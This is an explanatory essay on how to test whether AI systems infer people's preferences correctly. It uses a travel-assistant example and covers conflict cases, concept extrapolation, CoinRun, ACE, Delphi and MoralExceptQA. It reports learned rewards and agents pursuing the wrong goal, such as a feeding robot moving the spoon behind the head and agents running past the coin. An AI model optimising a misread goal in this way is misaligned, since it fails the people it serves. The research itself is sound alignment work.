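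The tester could ask for the traveller's answers after reflection, by showing them the full cost and emissions of each option, letting them compare several trips, and inviting them to revise their answers. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys should act as architects who help build a defensible answer, instead of archaeologists who dig one up. Some economists eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but those penalties may have taught people to be consistent without revealing what they wanted all along. If the revised answers are used as the key, a high score means that the system predicted the answers this particular process produces, so the tester needs to describe the process.

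Testers can also ask repeatedly, varying the wording and order. Ghafouri and colleagues use this to separate weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them. If someone gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting, the ratings probably don't reflect a preference. If they choose the train in 75% of contexts because cost and emissions both matter to them, they have a real but weak preference. Testers can then mark both options correct or compare the system's predicted probability with 75%. Accepting both options makes the test easier to pass, so testers should report how often they do this.

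The key can also count "undecided" as a correct answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for being undecided. A person can be indifferent, as when asked whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, or conflicted, as when asked to choose between their mother and a thousand strangers. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people about kidney choices and found signs of indecision in 18. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

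An assistant can safely pick either option for someone who is indifferent, but it should ask someone who is conflicted. If a test gives credit for asking, it must also penalise asking when the person has a clear answer, or a system could pass by always asking.

Some priorities will be missing from the key even if every answer is firm. Flanigan and Si consider someone who cares mostly about equality and slightly about favouring family. Suppose we ask this person whether a relative or a stranger should get each of two identical gifts, asking about each gift separately without saying who gets the other. Equality gives them no reason to prefer either recipient, so their slight preference for family leads them to choose the relative both times. A system that gave both gifts to the relative would match the key but violate what the person cares about most. To catch this, the tester has to ask how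 both gifts should be divided.

### When a concept comes apart

Sometimes the concepts people use to state their preferences cause the difficulty. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for when the features on which someone built a goal used to go together but separate in a new setting. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain came together, so people could define death by the heart alone. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and replace it with another, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest them for causing deaths.

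Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation, which extends a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Researchers have tried this on images and consider games a natural next step. Concept extrapolation does more than remove a surface cue. The traveller in our example may have known all along that price didn't matter to them, but people who feared death before heart surgery existed had never needed to decide which features of death they feared.

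The transplant case still has a single right answer, because almost everyone would agree that a patient who is up and about the next day did not die, but other cases may not have one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The everyday idea of temperature, for instance, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel. Armstrong also denies that there is a complete set of human values to discover, and argues that how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth has no defined answer for people who have not worked it out.

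If a concept can reasonably be extended to new situations in several ways, an answer key with one answer per case tests whether the system agrees with the tester's choice of extension. Armstrong suggests combining the possible extensions conservatively, usually by looking for an outcome that is decent under all of them. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that two extensions might be exactly opposed in the new setting. Armstrong replied that a complete reversal should have left some trace in the person's earlier behaviour, but accepted that directly opposed values are very hard to combine.

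When carbon offsets are available, the traveller's idea of a "clean" trip could mean either burning little fuel or adding little carbon overall. A train ticket with offsets included would satisfy both meanings, so an answer key could mark it correct without settling which one the traveller has in mind. The meanings conflict if the only options are a flight with offsets and a coach without them. If the traveller can't say which matters more even after thinking about it, the key should give credit for asking and mark neither booking as correct.

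## Cases that separate two readings of the same choices

The traveller may know what they want on the eleventh trip, unlike in the case of the flight with carbon offsets, and only the assistant's evidence may be ambiguous. The ten earlier trips fit two readings of what the traveller wants, "take the cheaper option" and "take the cleaner option", which predict the same choices on those trips. A conflict case is one in which two such readings recommend different options. Testing with conflict cases takes four steps.

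1. List the readings that fit the source evidence.
2. Find cases where they disagree. The eleventh trip is one, because the train is cleaner and the flight is cheaper. The options should otherwise be as similar as possible, or the traveller might pick the train because it leaves at a better hour. The differences in price and emissions should also be large, since people often contradict themselves in close calls.
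3. Ask the person, and keep the answer from the system.
4. Score each reading against the answers, and then score the system.

If the traveller cares only about emissions and always answers accordingly, the readings score as follows:

| | Cases where the readings agree | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" reading | 100% | 0 errors, 100% |
| "Cheap" reading | 100% | All errors, 0% |

Testers should report the score on conflict cases separately, because a few failures are easy to overlook in an overall score. On a test with 95 agreeing cases and 5 conflict cases, an assistant that always books the cheaper option would score 95% while getting all 5 conflict cases wrong.

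One conflict case is rarely enough, because people slip. If the traveller gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a single choice of the train favours "clean" over "cheap" by 4 to 1. Three train choices in different cases favour "clean" by 64 to 1, if the slips are independent.

The problem is common throughout machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in real use, because of arbitrary choices in how developers trained them.

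### Causal confusion in reward learning

Causal confusion means that a model relies on a surface cue. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of this in rewards learned from comparisons, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to someone's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on someone's arm.

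The researchers used each task's known true reward, rather than human judgments, to pick the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs. They varied the quality of the attempts by making a skilled robot act at random some of the time. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train a new robot to maximise the model's score.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
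|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored the worse robots above the better ones, so the reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the Feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward and −27 under the true reward. The robot trained on the true reward scored 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one.

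Nearly all the recorded feeding attempts approached the mouth from the front, so they fitted both "bring the spoon close to the mouth" and "move the spoon as far towards the back of the head as possible". The model learned something like the second, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The held-out pairs contained few, if any, conflict cases like this, but reinforcement learning led the robot to one because it drives a robot towards whatever scores highest.

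In Reacher, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model also received joint angles and rotation speeds. These were distractor features, meaning inputs that don't affect the true reward. Faster rotation coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the distractors drastically improved its performance. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the model had misused a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A tester who checks only for reliance on irrelevant features would miss that kind of error.

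Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect answers. One simulated user chose less reliably when two attempts were close in quality, one gave less weight to the early part of an attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. With the first and third users, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the resulting robots did far worse. In one set of comparisons, fewer than 3% of the first user's answers were wrong.

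To see how this could happen, the researchers measured the distance between the learned and true rewards in Feeding. In the situations that supplied the comparisons, the model trained on noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that robots reached during reinforcement learning, the model trained on noisy answers was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

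Missing information was even more harmful. In a separate comparison on Feeding, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe everything that mattered, but 4.0% of the time when the reward model could not observe the food. It then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the failures came from the inferred reward rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

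Itch Scratching resisted every remedy. The researchers removed the distractors, gave perfect answers and supplied all the relevant measurements, and the robot still failed. A scratch requires touching the right spot, moving a little from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard, and the model did not assemble these into one idea. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that stated whether a scratch had occurred. (Learning was easier in another task, a running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. With enough comparisons, the learned reward there roughly agreed with the true one.)

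Whether a model learns a surface cue instead of the real goal can also depend on its random start. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal, in some cases carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a good sign of success, but the agent could also calm the water by standing still elsewhere. Chen and colleagues ran each method five times from different random starts and found that its average result depended mainly on how many of those runs learned the wrong reading. A tester who trains a model only once may therefore see it pass when another run would fail.

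### CoinRun

The best-known conflict case comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

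The game gave the correct reward throughout training, so nobody had to infer a preference. The ambiguity still arose because "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same points.

An agent that dies or gets stuck reveals little about its goal, so Langosco and colleagues counted those failures separately. Because an agent can also touch the coin by accident, they estimated how often agents would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin slightly less often than that.

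Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. A little variety helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a gradually larger region, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

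They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. This is a mistake if the person wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things, and the training is consistent with both. We can learn which reading the agent follows from this test, but only the person can tell us which one they meant.

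### Systems that look for rival readings

So far, a human has had to list the readings and find where they disagree. Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built an image benchmark called HappyFaces to test whether a system can do both. In its labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A system could learn these labels by recognising expressions or by reading text. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word, and the system must use them to produce two classifiers, one for each feature. A human could then choose between the two by labelling one image in which the face and word conflict.

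The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a balanced set of new images. Two classifiers that both classify by the word would score 75%, since one would always be right and the other half the time. The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images where face and word conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, Aligned AI's method scored 92.5%. An earlier method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also learns several classifiers that fit the same labels, but works best at a mix rate of around 50%, where the expression gives no clue to the word.

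*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes Aligned AI's method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The method trains two classifiers to give the correct label to every labelled image. It then finds the unlabelled images on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree there more confidently. This exaggerates small accidental differences between the classifiers until each follows a distinct feature.

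The user must first set a minimum for how often the features conflict. The method did poorly when Daniels and colleagues set this minimum to 50% and the true rate was lower. They suggest ways of estimating the rate from unlabelled data, but describe their rule for choosing the minimum as somewhat ad hoc.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied ACE to the game. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

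| Agent | Extra information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Script that keeps moving right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | None | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | Images from 50 levels, without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | The same images, plus one human choice between two pictures | 71.70% |

ACE produced two candidate rewards from the images, which matched "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". The prudent agent pursued the average of the two. For the other agent, a human looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the correct reward. That agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

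Only the prudent agent's result counts as transfer in the strict sense, because the other agent received further evidence about what the person wanted. The other agent had also practised in the new kind of level, so familiarity may explain some of its advantage over the standard agent, which had not. Its behaviour still suggests that it was trying to get the coin. In one level it jumped over the coin and went back for it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

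The best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, so Armstrong and colleagues go too far when they describe the CoinRun problem as solved. They did not test an agent trained on real rewards in the new levels. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how many misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

### Matching new objects by intent

GIFT, the robot method from Amin and colleagues, is designed to pick the right reading by inferring the person's goal. A language model (GPT-4o) compares the person's demonstrations with other movements in the same scenes and describes a goal that would explain the difference, such as packing art supplies. When new objects appear, the language model matches each one to a familiar object that serves the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. The robot then applies its old reward as if the new object were the familiar one,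 so modelling clay gets the same reward as a paintbrush would.

The researchers tested GIFT in simulation on four tasks, with new objects and layouts and more than 50 objects in total. The robot had to keep a mug of liquid away from things that water would damage, sweep paper away from a spill, pack a backpack, or put things in a drawer. The last two tasks each had two possible goals. The backpack was for either art supplies or reading material, and the drawer was for either valuables or electronics.

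The experiment compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects: by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, and by asking the same language model without telling it the inferred goal. The score was pairwise accuracy on 250 pairs of movements per scene, with half a point for a tie. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks.

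For the backpack and drawer, the researchers also chose objects that would make the readings conflict. Besides the toothbrush, they included a broomstick, which looks like a paintbrush. A metal paintbrush could be grouped with a wooden pencil as art supplies or with a screwdriver as metal things. GIFT made fewer errors on these objects than baselines that matched by appearance or wording. Even when the researchers tuned those two baselines using the correct answers, reducing one kind of error increased another. On a physical robot arm, GIFT also favoured the clay for packing and an iPhone for storing over irrelevant objects.

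These results show that GIFT can recover goals the researchers chose, all of which were familiar categories. Its prompt instructs the language model to describe kinds of objects and avoid naming particular ones, which would misrepresent the goal of someone who wanted to pack one particular paintbrush because it was a gift. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred goal may be too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT infers a goal even when the evidence is uncertain. The prompt does request three possible motivations in order of likelihood, but GIFT has no step where the person chooses between them.

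### Readings that nobody listed

The method's main limit is that a tester can build a conflict case only for a rival reading that a person or system has thought of. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin always sat next to a wall at the end of the level. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "run to the right", but it doesn't separate "run to the right" from "reach the wall", because an agent with either goal would still run to the end of the level.

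Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on those values. The critic and the component that chooses the agent's moves had learned different wrong readings, and watching the agent play would have revealed only one.

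The missing reading of the traveller's choices might be a preference for legroom. If the train was roomier on all eleven trips, choosing it on the eleventh rules out "cheap" but fits "roomy" just as well as "clean". A good score on conflict cases therefore supports a reading only against rivals that predict different choices in those cases.

Automatic searches can make the list longer, but they can miss things too. Training several models and looking for disagreement fails if they all rely on the same cue, and *Diversify and Disambiguate* found that some existing ensemble methods did not help when two features coincided completely. ACE trains its classifiers to disagree, but Daniels and colleagues concede that the classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant. Optimising the learned reward in simulation, as Tien and colleagues did, can expose a reading that nobody had imagined, such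 as one that rewards feeding the back of someone's head, but only if the simulation includes the situations in which that reading goes wrong.

People can also supply readings by giving reasons for their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train reward models on comparisons that come with short explanations, such as "avoids collisions". Their method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines under distribution shift, and the resulting behaviour was up to twice as good in new tasks. If the traveller explains that they like having room to stretch out, the tester can add "roomy" to the list and offer a choice between a cramped train and a spacious flight at the same price.

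## New combinations of familiar considerations

Suppose the traveller's record had been good enough for the assistant to learn how much the traveller cares about price, emissions, legroom and delays individually. The assistant could still misjudge a trip that combines them in a new way. The traveller might accept a cramped seat on a punctual train and a delay on a roomy one, but refuse a train that is both cramped and late. A compositional test checks for such mistakes by using new combinations of considerations that each appeared separately in the evidence.

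### Withholding cells from a grid

To build such a test, the tester combines the considerations in every possible way and keeps some of the combinations out of the source data. The grid below pairs each of four acts with each of four purposes and shows invented scores for one person. A positive score means the act is acceptable for that purpose, and a negative score means it is not.

| Act | To pass the time | To win a bet | To cheer up a child | To save a life |
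|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing in the street | −1 | 0 | 4 | withheld |
| Skipping work | withheld | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Telling a lie | −3 | withheld | 2 | 5 |
| Breaking a neighbour's window | −4 | −3 | withheld | 4 |

No two withheld cells share a row or column, so the examples given to the system still pair every act with three purposes and every purpose with three acts. If the system fails on a withheld cell, the cause cannot be an unfamiliar act or purpose.

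A person's past choices can include every consideration and still not reveal the separate effect of each. The traveller's ten trips were all either cheap and clean or expensive and dirty, which are only two of the four possible combinations. Separating the effect of price from that of cleanliness takes a third combination.

An additive model gives each act and each purpose a number and adds the two to predict a score. The acts get −1, −2, −3 and −4 from top to bottom, and the purposes get 0, 1, 5 and 8 from left to right. These numbers reproduce all twelve visible scores exactly. For the withheld cells, they predict 7 for singing to save a life, −2 for skipping work to pass the time, −2 for lying to win a bet, and 1 for breaking a window to cheer up a child.

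The last prediction also follows from three visible cells. A lie told to pass the time scores −3 and a lie told to cheer up a child scores 2, so the better purpose adds 5. The additive model assumes that this purpose adds the same 5 to breaking a window, which raises the score from −4 to 1.

Now suppose the person's own scores for the withheld cells are 7, −2, −2 and −4. This person thinks that cheering up a child excuses a lie but does nothing to excuse damaging a neighbour's property. The effect of one consideration depends on another, which is called an interaction. The additive model is wrong by 5 points and predicts that the act is acceptable. Its perfect fit to the source data did not reveal this error.

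If the tester checks only the verdicts, the additive model gets three of the four withheld cells right. A cruder model, which ignores the act and averages the visible scores for each purpose, also fails only on the window. It predicts 5 for saving a life, about −2.7 for passing the time, −1.3 for winning a bet and 3 for cheering up a child. A tester should therefore run baselines that use only one part of each case, and withhold some cells in which the other part changes the verdict.

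### What language and image tests control

Much of this method comes from research on whether language models can understand new sentences made of familiar words. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, specify that every part and every rule for combining parts in the test must appear in training, but none of the test's combinations may.

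In the SCAN benchmark, a model must turn commands into sequences of actions. A model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should be able to carry out "jump twice and turn left". In CFQ, a model must turn questions, such as who directed a certain film, into database queries. CFQ's harder splits keep each part about as common in the test set as in training, while making the combinations as different as possible. Otherwise, a model might fail on a combination simply because one of its parts was rare.

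Fu and Liu tested small open models from 2024. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B got 81.1% of CFQ's harder splits right and 69.0% of a SCAN split with new uses of "turn left". On a SCAN split that required longer sequences than any in training, it got 11.9%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only exactly correct outputs raised these figures to 83.1%, 71.5% and 18.5%. When the fine-tuned models made mistakes on new combinations, they often reproduced a structure common in training. A model of someone's preferences could similarly predict the usual verdict on an act when a new combination of considerations calls for a different one.

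Each SCAN command has one correct output, given by a fixed rule for combining the command's parts. Someone testing an inferred preference has no such rule to check answers against and must ask the person instead.

Combinations can also be new to different degrees. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, studied this using images with known features, such as a small blue cube. Their index, c, is the smallest number of relevant features that any test image may share with its closest training image. With three features and c = 2, a model tested on a small blue cube may have seen a small blue ball, a small red cube and a large blue cube, so every pair of the test image's features is familiar. With c = 1, some test images share only one feature with their closest training image. With c = 0, the features themselves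 can be new, and the test is no longer compositional.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. No model generalised properly at c = 0, and almost all were perfect on combinations they had seen in training. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with c. Some earlier studies used c = 1, while others let test images differ from training images in just one feature, so their scores were not comparable.

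A system may pass a test on a new combination because it has already seen part of that combination. For example, lying to a friend to spare their feelings combines an act, a person and a purpose. A system may have stored "lying to a friend" as a single unit, without working out what the lying and the friendship each contribute. It could still pass if the source data included lying to a friend for other purposes, but it would have no basis for a judgment if the data included no lies to friends. Testers who vary three or more considerations should therefore report how many of them each test case shares with its nearest source case.

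### Choosing a rule, combining rules and inferring one

A system can sometimes pass a test without combining anything, because one of the rules it already knows gives the right answer. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn tasks from examples without retraining, proposes a way to check for this. The robot places objects, and the objects and movements stay the same while what it must learn from the examples changes.

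| What the robot must do | What it already knows | What the examples must teach |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a known rule | One routine for the left bin and one for the right | Which routine to use |
| Combine known rules | A rule about colour and a rule about order | That both apply at once |
| Infer a new rule | The objects and how to place them | Which size goes in which slot |

Suppose the assistant has learned that the traveller prefers the cheapest option on work trips and the cleanest on holidays. To book another work trip, it only has to choose the right rule, but to book a work trip with a holiday attached, it has to combine the two, and the traveller's past choices may not show how. If the traveller is bringing a baby for the first time, the assistant may need a rule that it couldn't have learned from any earlier choice. Failure in that case is weak evidence about its ability to combine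 rules, so a tester should score such cases separately.

Huang and colleagues point out that learning a new rule requires enough examples to rule out the alternatives. They also cite evidence that language models sometimes benefit from examples with incorrect labels, apparently because the examples help them recognise a familiar kind of task. Better performance after seeing an example is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the rule the example was meant to teach.

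### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, the best-known attempt to predict judgments of acts in varied circumstances. Delphi is a language model that takes a short description and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The researchers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations that they compiled from existing datasets. The judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

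Delphi's answers change with small changes in the description. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also labels skipping work out of laziness as wrong, but skipping optional work out of laziness as okay.

The bear examples do not require considerations to interact, although these answers look like skilled combination. An additive model would give the same three verdicts if killing a bear counted moderately against an act, saving a child strongly in its favour and pleasing a child slightly in its favour.

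Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of held-out examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, matched 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them, so much of its deficit came from not having seen what kind of answer to give. GPT-4, from 2023, matched 79.5% without examples. The comparison is weak evidence about current models.

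The 92.8% comes from a held-out test in which many combinations may have resembled those in training. Two further experiments by Jiang and colleagues test composition more directly.

One test of Delphi used 259 situations that added context of varying complexity to simple acts. Delphi was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3 on these. When the added context made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, but the direction and size of the change were both right only 74.5% of the time. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives an example of how a verdict can move the right way and still be badly off. Delphi found it okay to spend $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and objected only at $15 billion.

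In the other experiment, the researchers trained one version of Delphi only on simple situations, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included complex ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture was 89.7% accurate, compared with 87.1% for the other, even though its training set was one-seventh the size. Examples of combinations evidently helped. But the researchers scored both versions on the whole test set, so the result doesn't show how well the version trained on simple situations handled the complex ones. They also used grammatical complexity as a stand-in for moral complexity.

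Delphi sometimes failed where people rarely would, as in Jiang and colleagues' example of committing genocide if it creates jobs. The harm vastly outweighs the benefit, so getting this right doesn't require understanding a subtle interaction. The researchers found that such trade-offs were under-represented in the Norm Bank and trained an improved version with crowdworkers' judgments on queries that Delphi had got wrong. They also built a hybrid that splits a description into parts, collects Delphi's judgments on the parts and on paraphrases, adds general rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi also had trouble with unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's view that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, and contrasts this with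 an emergency, when people might excuse it.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project, and several of their criticisms concern what Delphi's accuracy can show. They doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, so a high score on the Norm Bank may not carry over to other situations. They also argue that short snippets leave out context that can change people's judgments, and that the data mix morality with other matters. For example, Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is health advice more than a moral judgment.

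Combining familiar elements can make a phrase ambiguous. In one of its published examples, Delphi ranks stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger". Talat and colleagues note that the first phrase could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. A tester who scores the verdict without settling the phrase's meaning cannot tell whether Delphi made a moral error or misread the phrase.

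Talat and colleagues object more broadly that a system that issues moral verdicts sets norms, whatever its builders intend, and that averaging people's opinions is no substitute for debate. Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi describes the judgments of particular participants without endorsing them, and concede that it has absorbed social biases. Talat and colleagues also argue that even a well-fitted model could at best reproduce what the same population would have answered at the time. This narrower point matters more for a test of transfer. Delphi's scores, like any based on other people's answers, don't show how one member of the group would weigh a new combination of considerations.

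### When people accept an exception

Exceptions to rules are a good place to look for interactions, because a fact that excuses one breach may be irrelevant to another. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They argue that systems with fixed rules will miss exceptions because the rules are too general, and that systems trained on examples will miss exceptions very different from those examples.

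Of 407 people recruited online, 301 passed attention checks and had their answers kept. Each participant read about a line at a deli, at a bathroom or at airport security, and judged whether various people could go to the front. There were 25 scenarios in all, including one in which a customer had dropped a spoon and needed another. Participants also estimated how long each person would hold up the line, how much that person would gain, how much the others would lose, and what would happen if everyone in that position did the same.

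Awad and colleagues point out that asking for a glass of tap water may delay a line as much as ordering a soda, yet cutting in seems fine for the water and wrong for the soda. A model that only subtracts points for delay would treat the two alike. To distinguish them, a model must also represent whether the person wants what everyone else is waiting to buy. The researchers extend CP-nets to capture this dependence. CP-nets are a format for conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat.

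*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of study into MoralExceptQA, a test for language models. It has 148 short cases: 66 about cutting in line, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property, and 28 about a rule the researchers invented, which bans cannonball jumps into a pool at a summer camp. For each case, a model must predict whether people would allow the exception.

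| Rule | Case | People who would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours | 4.7% |
| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88.4% |
| No damaging property | Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3.3% |
| No damaging property | Hank paints over a mural because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 86.7% |
| No cannonballs, to protect art from splashes | A small child jumps quietly but makes a big splash | 31.7% |
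| No cannonballs, to avoid distracting noise | A child jumps in to escape a bee | 70.3% |

The property cases form a grid much like the one above. Hank's reason for doing the damage ranges from $100 to $1 million, and the most extreme reason is a threat to his son's life. The damage ranges from painting a mailbox blue to breaking every window.

The pool cases show why a sum can be the wrong kind of model. A quiet child who makes a big splash defeats the purpose of a rule that protects art, but not of one that prevents noise. A loud child who barely splashes defeats the purpose of the noise rule, but not of the art rule. Suppose someone forbids the two jumps that defeat the rule's purpose and allows the other two. An additive model scores each case by adding a weight for the child to a weight for the rule, and it must give forbidden jumps negative scores and allowed jumps positive ones. But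 the two forbidden cases must have the same total as the two allowed ones, because each pair includes each child once and each rule once. Two negative scores can't add up to the same total as two positive ones, so no choice of weights will work.

Jin and colleagues also designed a prompt, MoralCoT, that takes a language model through several steps of moral reasoning before it answers. It beat the best of seven existing language models by 6.2% on F1, a score that penalizes both missed exceptions and false ones. This suggests that breaking the judgment into steps helped the models of 2022. Showing that the steps were the real reasons for the verdicts would require separate tests.

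A system that never allowed an exception would be right in about 61% of all the cases and 80% of the property cases, so raw accuracy on this test should be compared with that baseline. The answer key also converts the percentage of people who would allow each exception into a yes or no. The quiet child with the big splash and the man breaking windows for $100 both count as "no", although nearly a third of people would have let the child jump. Jin and colleagues chose cases unlikely to appear in any model's training data, but they did not control that data, so they could not guarantee that each consideration was familiar and each combination new.

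### Scoring features and adding them up

Developers can also build the separation of considerations into the reward model itself. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, use a language model to score each answer on 13 named features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and whether it has enough detail. They add the answer's length and fit one weight per feature to people's comparisons. The result is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum:

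P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ₁(A₁ − B₁) + λ₂(A₂ − B₂) + … )

A₁ and B₁ are the two answers' scores on the first feature, and λ₁ is its weight. On the HH-RLHF comparisons, with GPT-3.5 scoring the features, the weight was 0.187 for factuality and 0.235 for detail. Suppose answer A is one standard deviation more factual than B, one standard deviation less detailed, and otherwise equal. The sum is 0.187 − 0.235 = −0.048, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 49% of the time.

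To test robustness, Go and colleagues trained two compositional models and two standard reward models, using a separate set of 10,000 comparisons for each model in a pair. They used one model to select the highest-scoring answer from up to 256, then measured how much the other model's score for that answer differed. The gap was much smaller for the compositional models. In another experiment, they treated an existing reward model as the true preference, trained new models on its preferences and again selected the highest-scoring answers. As the number of candidates grew, the compositional models' scores stayed closer to the "true" ones.

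In a further test, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the answer each model chose as the best of 16 with one picked at random from the same 16.

| Model that chose the answer | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, features scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

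The fairest comparison is between the two models that use Flan-T5, a smaller language model. The compositional model was clearly better on HH-RLHF, but the difference on SHP was smaller than the standard error of either figure. Go and colleagues acknowledge that they used a language model instead of people as the judge.

The method did improve robustness as the experiments measured it. But a model with only 14 weights can fit few accidental patterns in the data, so two such models will tend to agree even if they share a mistake. In a weighted sum, extra detail adds as much to a false answer as to a true one, whereas people may well find a detailed falsehood worse than a vague one. The language model does consider the question when it scores each feature, so the scores may reflect some interactions. Although the models are called "compositional", the experiments did not withhold particular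 combinations of features, so they cannot show how well the models handle new ones.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

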